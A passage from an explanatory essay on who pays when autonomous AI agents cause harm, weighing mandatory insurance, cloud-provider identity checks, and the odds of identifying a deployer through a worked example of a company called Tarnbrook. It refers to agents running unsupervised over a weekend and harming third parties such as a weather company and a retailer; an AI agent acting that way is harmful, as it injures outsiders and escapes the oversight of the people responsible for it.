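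The company also wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily. It expects to lose $15,000 a year without insurance, but would pay $30,000 for the precaution and the cheaper policy together, and much of the benefit would go to strangers. So somebody has to require the insurance. A government could do this by law, or a cloud provider could ask for proof of cover before approving a very large quota. Going through the provider might be quicker, but a customer could move to one that didn't ask.

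Insurers would find this coverage hard to price at first, because they set premiums from past claims and few claims have involved agents. Many companies also use the same few models, so one fault could lead thousands of them to file claims in the same week. An insurer might respond by excluding the worst cases from its policies, which would leave the judgment-proof problem unsolved where it matters most.

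### Finding somebody to sue

Fines and lawsuits don't restrain the agent directly, because it has no money to lose. Liability affects the agent only if it leads a person or company to narrow its permissions, cap its spending or watch it more closely. They have to do this before an accident, because a lawsuit usually takes years and Tarnbrook's forty machines ran for a weekend.

Liability also works only if the victim can find out whom to sue. Suppose the company in the example can pay the full $1 million but has only a 40% chance of being identified. The precaution then saves it 40% of $40,000, or $16,000, which is less than the $20,000 the precaution costs. The company would buy the precaution only if the chance of identification were at least 50%. A company with false details in its provider's file may therefore be as careless as one with no money.

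The identity check helps here because the weather company may see only that the requests came from a cloud provider's address. It can ask a court to make the provider name the account holder, and the provider's records will lead to Tarnbrook. Tarnbrook can expect this, so the precaution keeps nearly its full value to a solvent company like it. However, the check doesn't show whether a customer could pay. A real company with real directors may own almost nothing, so proof of insurance would be more useful to a future victim than another passport.

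In September, the retailer can use the same records to trace the agent only as far as Tarnbrook. Holding Tarnbrook liable might make it guard its keys better. To trace the agent to whoever deployed or released it, the retailer would need technical evidence, such as the matching credentials and server name that connected OpenAI's agents with Hugging Face. Without such evidence, Tarnbrook may be the only party the retailer can sue, and whoever released the agent has no financial reason to be more careful with the next one.
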